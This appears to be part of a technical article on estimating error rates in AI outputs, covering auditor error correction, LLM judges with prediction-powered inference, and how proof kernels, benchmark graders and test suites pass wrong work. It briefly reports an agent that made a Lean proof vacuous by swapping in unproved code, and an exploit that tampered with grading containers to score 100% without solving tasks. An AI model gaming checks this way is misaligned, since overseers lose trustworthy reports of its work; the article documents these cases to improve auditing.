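Low error rates are hard to estimate even with good auditors, because the numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers. In the example, assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.9% instead of 1% raises the estimate from 0.2% to 0.31%. Assuming 1.1% lowers it to 0.09%, and assuming 1.2% makes it negative. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 points, auditors would have to label about 9,900 outputs already known to be correct. Having a second person recheck the 118 flagged outputs and remove the false alarms takes much less work.

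The estimate is negative whenever r is below f, and above 100% whenever r is above s. Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a guide to prevalence software, warns about such estimates. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for veterinary surveys, describes them as inconsistent with the assumed error rates. Chance can also produce them when the sample is small. Rounding a negative estimate up to zero would make the worker look perfect, so auditors should report the upper end of the confidence interval instead.

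The formula also needs values of s and f that apply to the outputs in the audit. Rates measured on one agent's outputs can be wrong for another's, as discussed in a later section.

### Clean audits by auditors who miss errors

The zero-error rule needs a similar correction. If auditors catch only a share s of the wrong outputs, they label all n random outputs "correct" with probability at most (1 − sδ)ⁿ. With s = 0.6, 299 clean labels put an upper bound of 1% on 0.6δ, so the upper bound on δ is about 1.7%. Lowering the bound on δ to 1% takes 498 clean labels. False alarms don't weaken this bound, because they only make a clean audit less likely.

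Auditors seldom know s exactly, but they can estimate it by mixing outputs already known to be wrong into the audit without telling the labelers. If the labelers catch 18 of 30 such outputs, the detection rate could plausibly be as low as 41%. Splitting the 5% error probability equally between the detection rate and the audit then gives an upper bound of 3.0% on δ, three times what 299 clean labels seem to support. As with checkers, planted faults may be easier to notice than a worker's natural errors, so wrong outputs saved from earlier audits make a better test.

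### Double labeling and adjudication

In blind double labeling, two people label each output without seeing each other's labels. They shouldn't see the checker's verdict either, since it could lead both to make the same mistake. An adjudicator, usually a more experienced person with more time, then settles the disagreements.

Suppose 25 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and two auditors each catch 80% of the wrong ones and flag 1% of the correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, the expected counts are:

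| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 16 | 0.1 |
| Only one flags it | 8 | 19.3 |
| Neither flags it | 1 | 955.6 |

The auditors agree on 97.3% of the outputs, even though each misses a fifth of the wrong ones. The estimated error rate would be 1.6% if we counted only the outputs that both flag, and 4.3% if we counted those that either flags. If an adjudicator correctly settles the 27 or so disagreements, the estimate becomes 2.4%, close to the true 2.5%.

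This works much less well if the auditors tend to miss the same errors. If both miss the same five outputs, the adjudicator never sees them and the reported rate is 2.0%. To detect this, the adjudicator should also review a random sample of the outputs that both auditors passed, with the results weighted as in a stratified sample.

Two sets of labels usually aren't enough to estimate how accurate the auditors are, because they provide only three numbers (how often each auditor flags an output and how often both do) for five unknowns (δ and two error rates per auditor). Ameur and colleagues show that three labelers are enough if their mistakes are independent given the truth. Two can be enough if an adjudicator first removes the false alarms. In the example, each auditor then has 20 confirmed errors, and 16 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 20 × 20/16 = 25. Ecologists use the same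 calculation, called capture–recapture, to count animals. The estimate is too low when the auditors tend to miss the same errors. For example, if both find the same 20 errors, the estimated total is 20, even if they both missed others.

Choi and colleagues add that if nobody has measured the auditors' reliability, one label per output generally doesn't determine the true rate, however many outputs people label. If an adjudicated set is used to measure their reliability, the final estimate still carries uncertainty about s and f, which a larger audit doesn't reduce.

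### Outputs the auditors can't decide

Auditors who must choose between "correct" and "wrong" will guess on hard cases, missing more errors if they tend to guess "correct" and raising more false alarms if they tend to guess "wrong". Either habit changes s and f, but the labels don't show it. An "uncertain" label separates these cases so the adjudicator can review them along with the disagreements.

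Any outputs still undecided after that count as wrong in an upper bound. If there are many, the standard of correctness is probably too vague, and the auditors should rewrite it and relabel the sample. They should also allow the "uncertain" label when they measure s and f, and count it the same way.

### Inverting a judge's flag rate

An LLM judge can label a whole log cheaply, but people still have to measure its detection and false-alarm rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply Rogan and Gladen's formula to judges and add a confidence interval. They state it for accuracy. For wrong outputs, suppose the judge flags a share r̂ of n outputs that have no human label. On a separate calibration set, which people have labeled, it flags a share ŝ of m₁ wrong outputs and a share f̂ of m₀ correct ones. Then:

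- δ̂ = (r̂ − f̂) / (ŝ − f̂)
- standard error = √[ r̂(1 − r̂)/n + δ̂² ŝ(1 − ŝ)/m₁ + (1 − δ̂)² f̂(1 − f̂)/m₀ ] / (ŝ − f̂)

The first term under the root is uncertainty from the judged outputs, and the other two come from the calibration set. The 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues first add one flagged and one unflagged output to each calibration group, and about two of each to the judged outputs. They also shift the center of the interval. For δ, they add 7.7 × [δ̂ŝ(1 − ŝ)/m₁ − (1 − δ̂)f̂(1 − f̂)/m₀], using the adjusted values throughout.

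Suppose a judge flags 650 of 10,000 outputs. In the calibration set, it flags 80 of 100 wrong outputs and 20 of 400 correct ones. The estimated error rate is (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 2%, and the adjusted interval runs from 0% to 4.6%. If people had instead labeled 500 random outputs and found 10 wrong, the interval would run from 1.0% to 3.6%. About 94% of the variance in the judge-based estimate comes from measuring the false-alarm rate on only 400 correct outputs, so judging a million more outputs would barely narrow the interval.

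In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration labels, the interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, as intended, while intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never did. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the interval's coverage was 95% to 99% for six models.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than one that uses the same number of human labels directly. For a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, their condition implies that the judge must make slightly fewer mistakes than the worker it audits. It must be right at least 98.1% of the time if the worker's error rate is 2%, and at least 99.0% of the time if the error rate is 1%. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close.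 GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Why high agreement can go with low savings

Choi and colleagues tested the same question on more pairs of models. Their label-efficiency ratio is the number of human labels that direct random auditing needs, divided by the number needed to calibrate a judge for the same precision:

η = δ(1 − δ)(s − f)² / [δ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − δ)√(f(1 − f))]²

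A ratio above 1 means the judge reduces the number of labels needed. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven, which gave 56 pairs per benchmark. The ratio exceeded 1 for only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro.

A judge's agreement with the answer key poorly predicted how many human labels it would save. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers correctly, but its ratio was 0.25, so using it as the judge would take four times as many human labels as direct auditing. GPT-5.5 was only slightly more accurate (89%) when judging answers from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but its ratio was 1.45, the highest of all, so it would take 31% fewer labels than direct auditing.

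The judge from the worked example helps explain this. It catches 80% of wrong outputs and flags 5% of correct ones:

| | 2% of outputs are wrong | 30% of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with the truth | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| Label-efficiency ratio | 0.22 | 1.59 |
| Human labels needed, compared with direct auditing | 4.5 times as many | 37% fewer |

When the worker is good, agreement is high mainly because most outputs are correct and the judge passes most outputs. But false alarms on the many correct outputs outnumber the real errors, so even a small uncertainty in the false-alarm rate f makes the estimate of the worker's error rate unreliable. This uncertainty matters less when the worker is weak, because the judge's mistakes are few compared with the worker's errors.

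These ratios are optimistic for the judge because they assume unlimited free judgments and leave out the human labels needed to find enough wrong outputs to calibrate it. At API prices from October 2026, each of the six favorable pairs would save money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 for the best pair to $21.55 for the worst. However, the comparison covers only estimators that invert the judge's flag rate, and there are better ways to use its verdicts.

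### Correcting the judge with a random sample

In a safer design, the judge labels every output, and people label a random subset of the same outputs. The subset shows how far the judge's flag rate is from the truth, and auditors subtract the difference. This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Let Fᵢ be 1 if the judge flags output i and 0 if it doesn't, and let Wᵢ be 1 if output i is wrong. Then:

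δ̂ = (average of Fᵢ over all outputs) + (average of Wᵢ − Fᵢ over the human-labeled outputs)

Suppose the judge flags 650 of 10,000 outputs, or 6.5%. People label a random sample of 500 and find 10 wrong. In that sample, the judge flagged 8 of the wrong outputs and 25 correct ones, for a total of 33. The correction is (10 − 33)/500, or −4.6 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 1.9%.

Rearranging the formula makes it clear why a bad judge can't bias the result:

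δ̂ = (average of Wᵢ over the labeled outputs) + (average of Fᵢ over all outputs − average of Fᵢ over the labeled outputs)

The first part is the ordinary estimate from human labels, 2.0%. The second part is the judge's flag rate in the log minus its flag rate in the sample, 6.5% − 6.6%. Because the sample is random, this difference is zero on average, whatever rule the judge follows. If the judge flagged every output, both rates would be 100% and the estimate would be exactly 2.0%.

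A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise, because the difference between the two flag rates varies from sample to sample. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies that difference by a weight, λ, chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. The best weight is close to 0 for a useless judge, which leaves the human estimate almost unchanged, and close to 1 for an excellent judge with a large log. In the example it is about 0.24, so the estimate becomes 2.0% − 0.24 × 0.1%, or about 1.98%.

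### Letting people label more of the flagged outputs

People don't have to label every kind of output at the same rate. Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) extends the design to unequal sampling probabilities and to better predictions than a yes-or-no verdict. Let gᵢ be a predicted probability that output i is wrong, based on the judge's verdict and anything else in the log. Let πᵢ be the probability that people label output i, and let Rᵢ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Then, summing over all N outputs:

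δ̂ = (1/N) Σ [ gᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Wᵢ − gᵢ) ]

If every gᵢ is zero, this is the plain inverse-probability weighting described in the section on sampling. If every πᵢ is the same and gᵢ is the judge's verdict, it is essentially PPI.

The predictions can be badly wrong without causing bias. Rᵢ/πᵢ equals 1 on average, so the two gᵢ terms cancel and only Wᵢ remains. According to Ameur and colleagues, this argument requires independent random selection, known probabilities above zero, valid human labels, and predictions that never use an output's own label. They meet the last condition by splitting the outputs into groups and predicting each group from labels in the others.

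In the example, people could label 250 of the 650 flagged outputs and 250 of the 9,350 others. They would typically find about 62 wrong outputs in the flagged sample and one in the other. Weighting each count by its group's size divided by 250 gives an estimated total of about 199 wrong outputs (62 × 2.6 + 1 × 37.4).

### How the estimators compare

The variance formulas give the following standard errors, in percentage points, for the same judge, 10,000 outputs and 500 human labels. All rows except the last assume that people label a simple random sample.

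| Method | 2% of outputs are wrong | 30% of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.63 | 2.05 |
| Inverting the judge's flag rate | 1.37 | 1.81 |
| PPI | 0.99 | 1.42 |
| PPI++ | 0.57 | 1.35 |
| AIPW, half the labels on flagged outputs | 0.43 | 1.44 |

When errors are rare, the judge is more useful for choosing which outputs people should read than for adjusting the average afterwards. But the 0.43 figure depends on finding about one wrong output among the 250 unflagged ones. Finding none or two instead would change the estimate by 0.37 points.

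Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that part of this ranking holds in general. With large random samples, PPI has a lower variance than the inversion unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance any well-behaved estimator can reach from yes-or-no verdicts and a uniform random sample. Maximum likelihood, which fits δ, s and f together, has the same variance.

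They then compared the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using 414 to 494 votes for each of three model pairs. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and a random 10% of the votes served as human labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Inverting the judge's flag rate | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
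| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 |

An interval 0.76 wide is nearly useless for a win rate, which must lie between 0 and 1. But even the best methods helped little here. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges were too weak to add much information, because their detection rates exceeded their false-alarm rates by only 0.14 to 0.46.

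*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also found that PPI++ handles weak judges best, though it can still fail. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one judge could barely tell Gemma 3's correct answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09). The inversion produced intervals that covered most of the range from 0 to 1. PPI++ did much better, but when Fiedler used it to compare Gemma 3 with another model, three of the four 95% intervals missed the true difference.

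Lee and colleagues show that the inversion has one advantage over PPI. If the human-labeled outputs have a different error rate from the rest, PPI becomes biased, but the inversion stays valid as long as s and f are the same in both. Auditors who can draw a random sample from the log should therefore use PPI++ or AIPW. If their labels come from elsewhere, such as a collection of saved errors, they can only use the inversion, and they can't check that the judge's s and f are the same there as in the log without labeling part of the log.

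### How many human labels a judge can replace

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning such an audit. Let n* be the number of human labels that would be enough without a judge, and let R² be the squared correlation between the human labels and the predictions from the judge's verdicts. If the judge labels N outputs, people need to label

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

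As N grows, the number of outputs people must label falls toward n*(1 − R²). If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, people must label 65 outputs when the judge labels 2,000, and at least 60 however many the judge labels.

For the judge in the example, R² is only 0.18 when 2% of outputs are wrong, so people still need to label 413 outputs to match the precision of 500 direct labels. When 30% are wrong, R² is 0.59 and 210 labels are enough. Designers need a pilot to estimate R², and a pilot that overestimates it will make the audit too small.

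Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove more generally that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. The limit applies to the example with a 2% error rate, where the judge is right 94.7% of the time and the worker 98%. It probably also applies to many audits of good workers, because a judge accurate enough to avoid the limit would often make a better worker.

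### Rare errors, flawed labels and panels of judges

PPI++ estimates its weight from the human labels, so it needs enough of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites Eyre and Madras's finding that PPI can do worse than ordinary statistics when labels are very scarce. The paper's software, evalstats, does not report judge-based statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for rare errors, because at an error rate of 2%, 15 randomly chosen outputs will include no wrong ones 74% of the time.

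The usual intervals for PPI++ also rely on the normal approximation, which fails when auditors find few errors or none. To certify a low error rate, auditors can apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to a simple random sample of human labels and ignore the judge. To include the judge as well, they can use the confidence sequence from Ameur and colleagues, which works with AIPW and is valid at any sample size.

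None of these methods corrects for the auditors' own mistakes. They adjust the judge's results toward the human labels, so if auditors miss 40% of wrong outputs and raise no false alarms, PPI will on average give 60% of the true rate. Auditors can correct this estimate by applying Rogan and Gladen's formula with their own s and f. Their mistakes also distort the judge's measured accuracy. A judge that misses the same subtle errors as the auditors will look more accurate than it is.

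A panel of judges is a poor substitute for human labels for the same reason. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, one method estimated a success rate from three judges' verdicts without human labels, assuming that the judges' mistakes were independent. As those mistakes became more alike, the average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. With AIPW and human labels on a random 10% of the outputs, the average error stayed below 1 point throughout.

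## Which kinds of check justify trusting surviving outputs

Labels are expensive, so designers will want to use them where errors are likely, and the kind of check is a good guide to where that is. A sound checker is right both when it passes an output and when it fails one. A proof kernel's passes come closest to this standard, followed by those of validators that apply a fixed rule, then test suites, then LLM checkers, although a carelessly written validator can be worse than a good test suite.

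### Proof kernels

When an LLM writes a proof in Lean, a large program called the elaborator translates it into a minimal logical language, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the translation step by step, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains. If the kernel accepts the proof, the proof establishes the formal statement unless the software has a bug.

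Such bugs do occur. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that appeared as checked in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, before a fix. But the kernel has versions in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

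In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its library Mathlib verified it within a day. They used several checkers, two of which are formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert export so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

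The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Earlier that month, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". According to Xataka, they are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but people have to judge whether the statement is right. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement takes one line and was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge hadn't written it.

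Checking whether a formally verified proof answers the intended question can be hard. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean guarantees that the proof is logically sound, but mathematicians are still debating whether it answers the original question.

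Software needs many more formal statements than a single theorem does. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 software repositories into Lean, with 2,705 specifications that the code must satisfy. People reviewed every specification. Coding agents then tried to prove that specifications were false for the reference code, impossible to satisfy, or inconsistent with one another. The researchers checked the results by hand and confirmed 38 defective specifications in 9 repositories.

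Two of the specifications contradicted each other. One required a Base64 decoder to treat "=" as padding, while the other required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". Three others stated that combining two lists of bits preserves the length of the first, which is false when the second is shorter. Mistranslated definitions accounted for 18 of the defects, and 16 of those were in one repository, so auditors should treat statements that share definitions as a cluster.

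The 38 defects amount to 1.4% of the specifications but affected 21% of the repositories, even after human review. Ye and colleagues left out repositories they could not bring to release quality, so unreviewed translations are probably worse. One agent found 33 of the defects and another found 30, including 25 that both found. The capture–recapture calculation from the previous section gives a total of about 40 (33 × 30/25), so the two agents probably missed few defects of this kind, unless they tend to miss the same ones.

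However, defects of this kind mostly cause missing proofs, because nobody can prove a false specification. Wrong passes come from specifications that are too weak. If the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an agent looking for contradictions in the specification will find none. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't ensure that specifications are correct or complete.

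A proof can also be about different code than the code that runs. In a shortest-path task from *Vero*, an agent defined the function in the proof as whatever answer the specification called for, which made the specification trivially true. It then attached an ordinary algorithm to run in the function's place. The program matched the reference on 20,440 generated graphs, but the theorem proved nothing about the algorithm. The benchmark's grader now rejects any implementation that uses the Lean feature that allows this substitution.

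A proof also doesn't cover the software underneath the verified code. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes how Claude ran about 106 million randomized tests on a compression library verified in Lean and found four crashing inputs and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code for compiled Lean programs. According to a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), both bugs lay outside what the proofs cover, and the library's own code had no memory errors.

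A kernel's fail proves less than its pass, because the theorem may still be true even if this particular proof doesn't check. Both verdicts are sound if the claim in the reliability model is "this proof is valid". If the claim is "this theorem is true", a fail leaves it open, and only a proof of the theorem's negation would show that it is false.

An audit of a system that relies on a proof kernel should therefore sample formal statements with their definitions and ask someone who knows the requirement whether they match it, but it doesn't need to sample the proofs.

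### Validators and benchmark graders

A deterministic validator applies a fixed rule to a result and gives the same verdict every time. If the rule covers the whole requirement, the verdict can be almost as good as a kernel's. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild engineering software from public specifications. One task was to rebuild a program that turns a hardware design into a circuit. For circuits without memory, the grader proves that the circuit matches the design for every possible input.

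Most graders of agent work check only part of the requirement. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, audited the official graders of six benchmarks by running them on candidates whose correctness they could establish independently. Some candidates were slightly wrong, such as a reference solution with one step removed, and others were correct but different from the reference. Five of the benchmarks use programs as graders:

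| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed defect | What the grader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 (33%) | Accepted a wrong candidate or rejected a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 (39%) | Accepted a run with a missing step or wrong argument (33), or couldn't tell from the database whether the agent had done anything (24) |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 (34%) | Gave full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes removed |
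| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 (18%) | Accepted a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 (8%) | Accepted a defective output |

For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the audit reports 6 defective tasks out of 66, but the researchers could test only 33, so 6 of 33 is the fairer figure. Most of the others were untestable because the reference solution failed its own tests in the researchers' environment. For Agents' Last Exam, the count is 27, which includes only defects that the researchers confirmed by running a candidate. Adding those found only by reading the grader's code would raise it to 62.

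These percentages are shares of tasks, not false-pass rates. A grader that would accept certain defective outputs does no harm if no worker ever produces them. The audit gives enough detail to estimate a rough false-pass rate for Terminal-Bench. The researchers made 133 damaged versions of correct results, for example by emptying a file or cutting the solution script short. The official tests rejected 89 and accepted 44, but 34 of the accepted versions still met every requirement. If all 89 rejected versions were defective, the tests passed 10 of 99 defective outputs, or 10%. The same calculation for TB-Science gives 5 of 105, or 5%.

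Much of that damage was crude, and subtler errors are harder to catch. When τ²-bench runs had a step removed or an argument changed, the graders caught every altered run on 89 tasks but an average of only 53% on the other 33. The false-pass rate averaged over all 122 tasks is about 13%, but all the missed errors are in those 33 tasks. If a worker often got those tasks wrong, the graders would pass a much larger share of its wrong runs than the average suggests.

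The individual defects show how a grading rule can fail to test whether a task was done correctly. One grader in Agents' Last Exam checks a data pipeline by comparing five totals, so it gives full marks even if the pipeline assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another looks for five text patterns in a script for analyzing survival times, and passes a solution that replaces the survival times with random numbers. A third rejects valid work, giving zero to standard syntax for a widely used job scheduler.

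The two audits found opposite errors to be more common. An LLM auditor of Agents' Last Exam found 91 ways in which graders were too lenient and 29 in which they were too strict. Liu, Dai and colleagues logged 28 defects in their own graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and only two accepted wrong work. How people found the defects probably explains much of the difference. In all but one of the 28 cases, the researchers first blamed the model and then discovered that the benchmark was wrong. People investigate when a good model fails unexpectedly, but a wrong pass looks like success, so a log of known defects is a poor guide to how common false passes are relative to false fails.

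One of the two wrong passes happened because the grader accepted a number the program reported about itself without checking it. The task was to build a solver for fluid flow, but a 134-line program with no computational grid could get full marks by evaluating formulas printed in the specification and reporting an error measure of zero. Liu, Dai and colleagues recommend recomputing such quantities from the submitted files, testing whether the prescribed method can reach the grading threshold, and investigating the grader when independently written solutions agree with one another but fail.

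A grader is also unsafe if the worker can alter it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. The tests ran in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and the graders relied on the output.

Designers who have no official grader may ask an LLM to write one. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, graders written by the *Veritas* system with the model GLM-5.2 rejected 89% of the damaged outputs that the official tests reject, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. These figures count missing verdicts as errors, but only 7 of 189 verdicts were missing. A system that discarded every output such a grader rejected would lose more than half of its correct work. With seven other agent setups, the share of accepted reference solutions was lower, at 30% to 42%.

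### Test suites that accept wrong work

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch plausible if it passes its tests, whether or not it is correct. The best evidence on the gap between plausible and correct patches comes from SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem coding benchmark mentioned in the section on sampling. Developers wrote its tests to confirm that their own fixes worked, not to tell every correct fix from every wrong one. In one issue, Django had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. They tested it only with passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

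*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. An LLM first wrote tests for code relevant to the patch that the existing tests didn't reach. It then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, along with new tests to reject them. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

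Some of the 2,184 patches may be correct, because new tests can be too strict as well. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening any test that rejected a patch equivalent to the developers' fix. But LLMs decided by majority vote which patches were equivalent, so the 19.8% figure depends partly on those votes.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) required stronger evidence before counting a passing patch as wrong. Two LLMs had to label the patch incorrect, and a script had to show that it changed behavior that was the same in the original code and the reference fix. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches from a small model, 26.1% met this standard. Another 37.3% were undetermined, so if the labels are right, between 26% and 63% of the passing patches were wrong. The lower figure may be a little high, because when two of the researchers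 each reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

Both studies used hidden tests. In a deployed system, the worker can often see the tests and revise its code until they pass, so a pass is weaker evidence that the code is correct, as a later section explains.

### Test suites that reject correct work

Tests can also require details that aren't in the task description. One Django task is to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters a very large year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", so a fix that returns the submitted values fails, even though the field already does this for other invalid dates. Correct fixes are often written differently from the developers' version, as were 45 of the 177 patches judged correct in a study that Wu and colleagues review.

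Zhang, Xu and colleagues looked for this defect in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Whenever an LLM judged that a test might be too strict, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. At least one test rejected a reasonable fix in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%. An LLM judged whether the fixes were reasonable. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 flagged tests without knowing the LLMs' verdicts, and both agreed in 33 cases that the issue left the tested detail open, so 55% is probably somewhat high. Of 79 randomly chosen tasks that the audit had cleared, only 2 had been cleared wrongly.

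Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two LLM judges to flag tasks with overly strict tests across entire benchmarks. The judges flagged 117 of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of 731 in SWE-bench Pro (35%), a harder successor. On tasks with known answers, they flagged 100 of the 112 with overly strict tests and 4 of the 94 with good tests. Correcting for these error rates with Rogan and Gladen's formula lowers the Verified figure only slightly, to 22.5%. But nearly all leading agents solve those 94 tasks, and the judges may raise more false alarms on harder ones.

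An OpenAI audit also found SWE-bench Pro badly affected. Aggarwal and Hu report that an automated pipeline judged 27.4% of its 731 tasks broken and human annotators 34.1%, which OpenAI summarized as about 30%. These figures cover all defects, but overly strict tests were among the main causes. The judges caught only 78% of the known overly strict tasks in Pro. Correcting for the ones they missed would raise their 35% to about 42%, assuming false alarms are as rare on Pro as on Verified. Since 42% is well above OpenAI's total for all defects, either the judges flag more good tasks on Pro or OpenAI used a narrower standard.

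Aggarwal and Hu then had an LLM loosen the overly strict tests in Verified and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions, of which 61% passed. Loosening tests also lets some wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the LLM to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% is therefore an upper estimate of the share of regraded patches that were correct.

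Taken together, the studies of Verified give rough error rates for its tests as a checker. Thirty agents and 500 tasks make 15,000 attempts, of which 11,041 passed and 3,959 failed. The results depend on how many of the failed attempts were correct:

| | No failed patch was correct | 61% of the 2,186 regraded patches were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches that passed | 2,184 | 2,184 |
| Wrong patches that failed | 3,959 | 2,626 |
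| False-pass rate | 36% | 45% |
| Correct patches that passed | 8,857 | 8,857 |
| Correct patches that failed | 0 | 1,333 |
| False-fail rate | 0% | 13% |

This assumes that both studies used mostly the same submissions and that SWE-ABS was right about every patch it rejected. It also counts missing patches as wrong. But the rates are so far from zero that the tests would still be unsound after any plausible correction.

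False fails also cluster in certain tasks. Among the SWE-Gym tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. For one task, adding a sentence stating the missing requirement raised the model's passes from zero to seven out of eight. Auditors looking for false fails should start with tasks that every worker fails, while keeping a random sample of the other fails for the estimate.

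### LLM checkers

When a proof kernel accepts an output, other software can recheck the proof. When an output passes tests, anyone can rerun them and read them to see what they cover. An LLM checker usually explains why it passed an output, but the explanation may be false, or the verdict may not follow from it. An LLM can explain a wrong verdict as fluently as a right one. The explanation is also LLM output, so it needs checking for the same reasons as the worker's output.

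Zhang, Bai and colleagues measured such errors in the official judge of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of how well agents use software tools. The judge is a single LLM that grades all the answers against lists of factual claims, and its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%.

| Answers given to the judge | Right verdict | Tasks with a wrong or changed verdict, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Pass | 25 (5%) |
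| A correct paraphrase | Pass | 47 (9%) |
| Numbers off by 4% | Pass | 100 (20%) |
| Numbers off by 6% | Fail | 40 (8%) |
| The same answer twice, at temperature zero | The same verdict both times | 72 (14%) |

Temperature zero is meant to remove randomness from a model's answers. Numbers just outside the allowed range are hard to catch, so the judge may well catch larger errors more often. But it is also given the correct answer, which most checkers inside a working system aren't. The small models that checked their own work on medical images had no reference answers and did far worse. The *QED* audit suggests that an LLM checker can also do well, but it takes labels to tell whether a particular one does.

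An LLM's objection is more useful if it includes a counterexample that other software can run. In the audit of Agents' Last Exam, an LLM reported 723 suspected defects in the graders, and 158 remained after a second LLM tried to refute them. The researchers built and ran counterexamples for 70 of these. The runs confirmed 36, refuted 2, and were inconclusive for 32, nearly always because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment. So nearly all the objections with a conclusive test were correct, and people can rerun the counterexamples without trusting either LLM.

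A counterexample can support only a fail verdict. Not finding one doesn't show that the work is correct, so an LLM's pass verdict still needs an audit. People may also have to decide whether a counterexample shows that the work violates a real requirement. The reviewers of the SWE-Gym patches sometimes disagreed with the LLMs about this.

The table compares what a pass from each kind of check establishes and what is left for an audit.

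| Kind of check | What a pass certifies | Typical failure | Is an audit still needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | The proof is correct for the formal statement | The statement or a definition doesn't match the requirement | Yes, of statements and definitions, but not of proofs |
| Validator whose rule covers the whole requirement | The result meets the requirement | The rule has a mistake, or the worker can alter the data it uses | Yes, mainly of the rule and its protection from the worker |
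| Validator or grader that covers part of the requirement | The result satisfies the rule | The rule leaves out something that matters | Yes, of passes and fails |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | Wrong code passes in untested cases, and correct code fails over details the task leaves open | Yes, of passes and fails |
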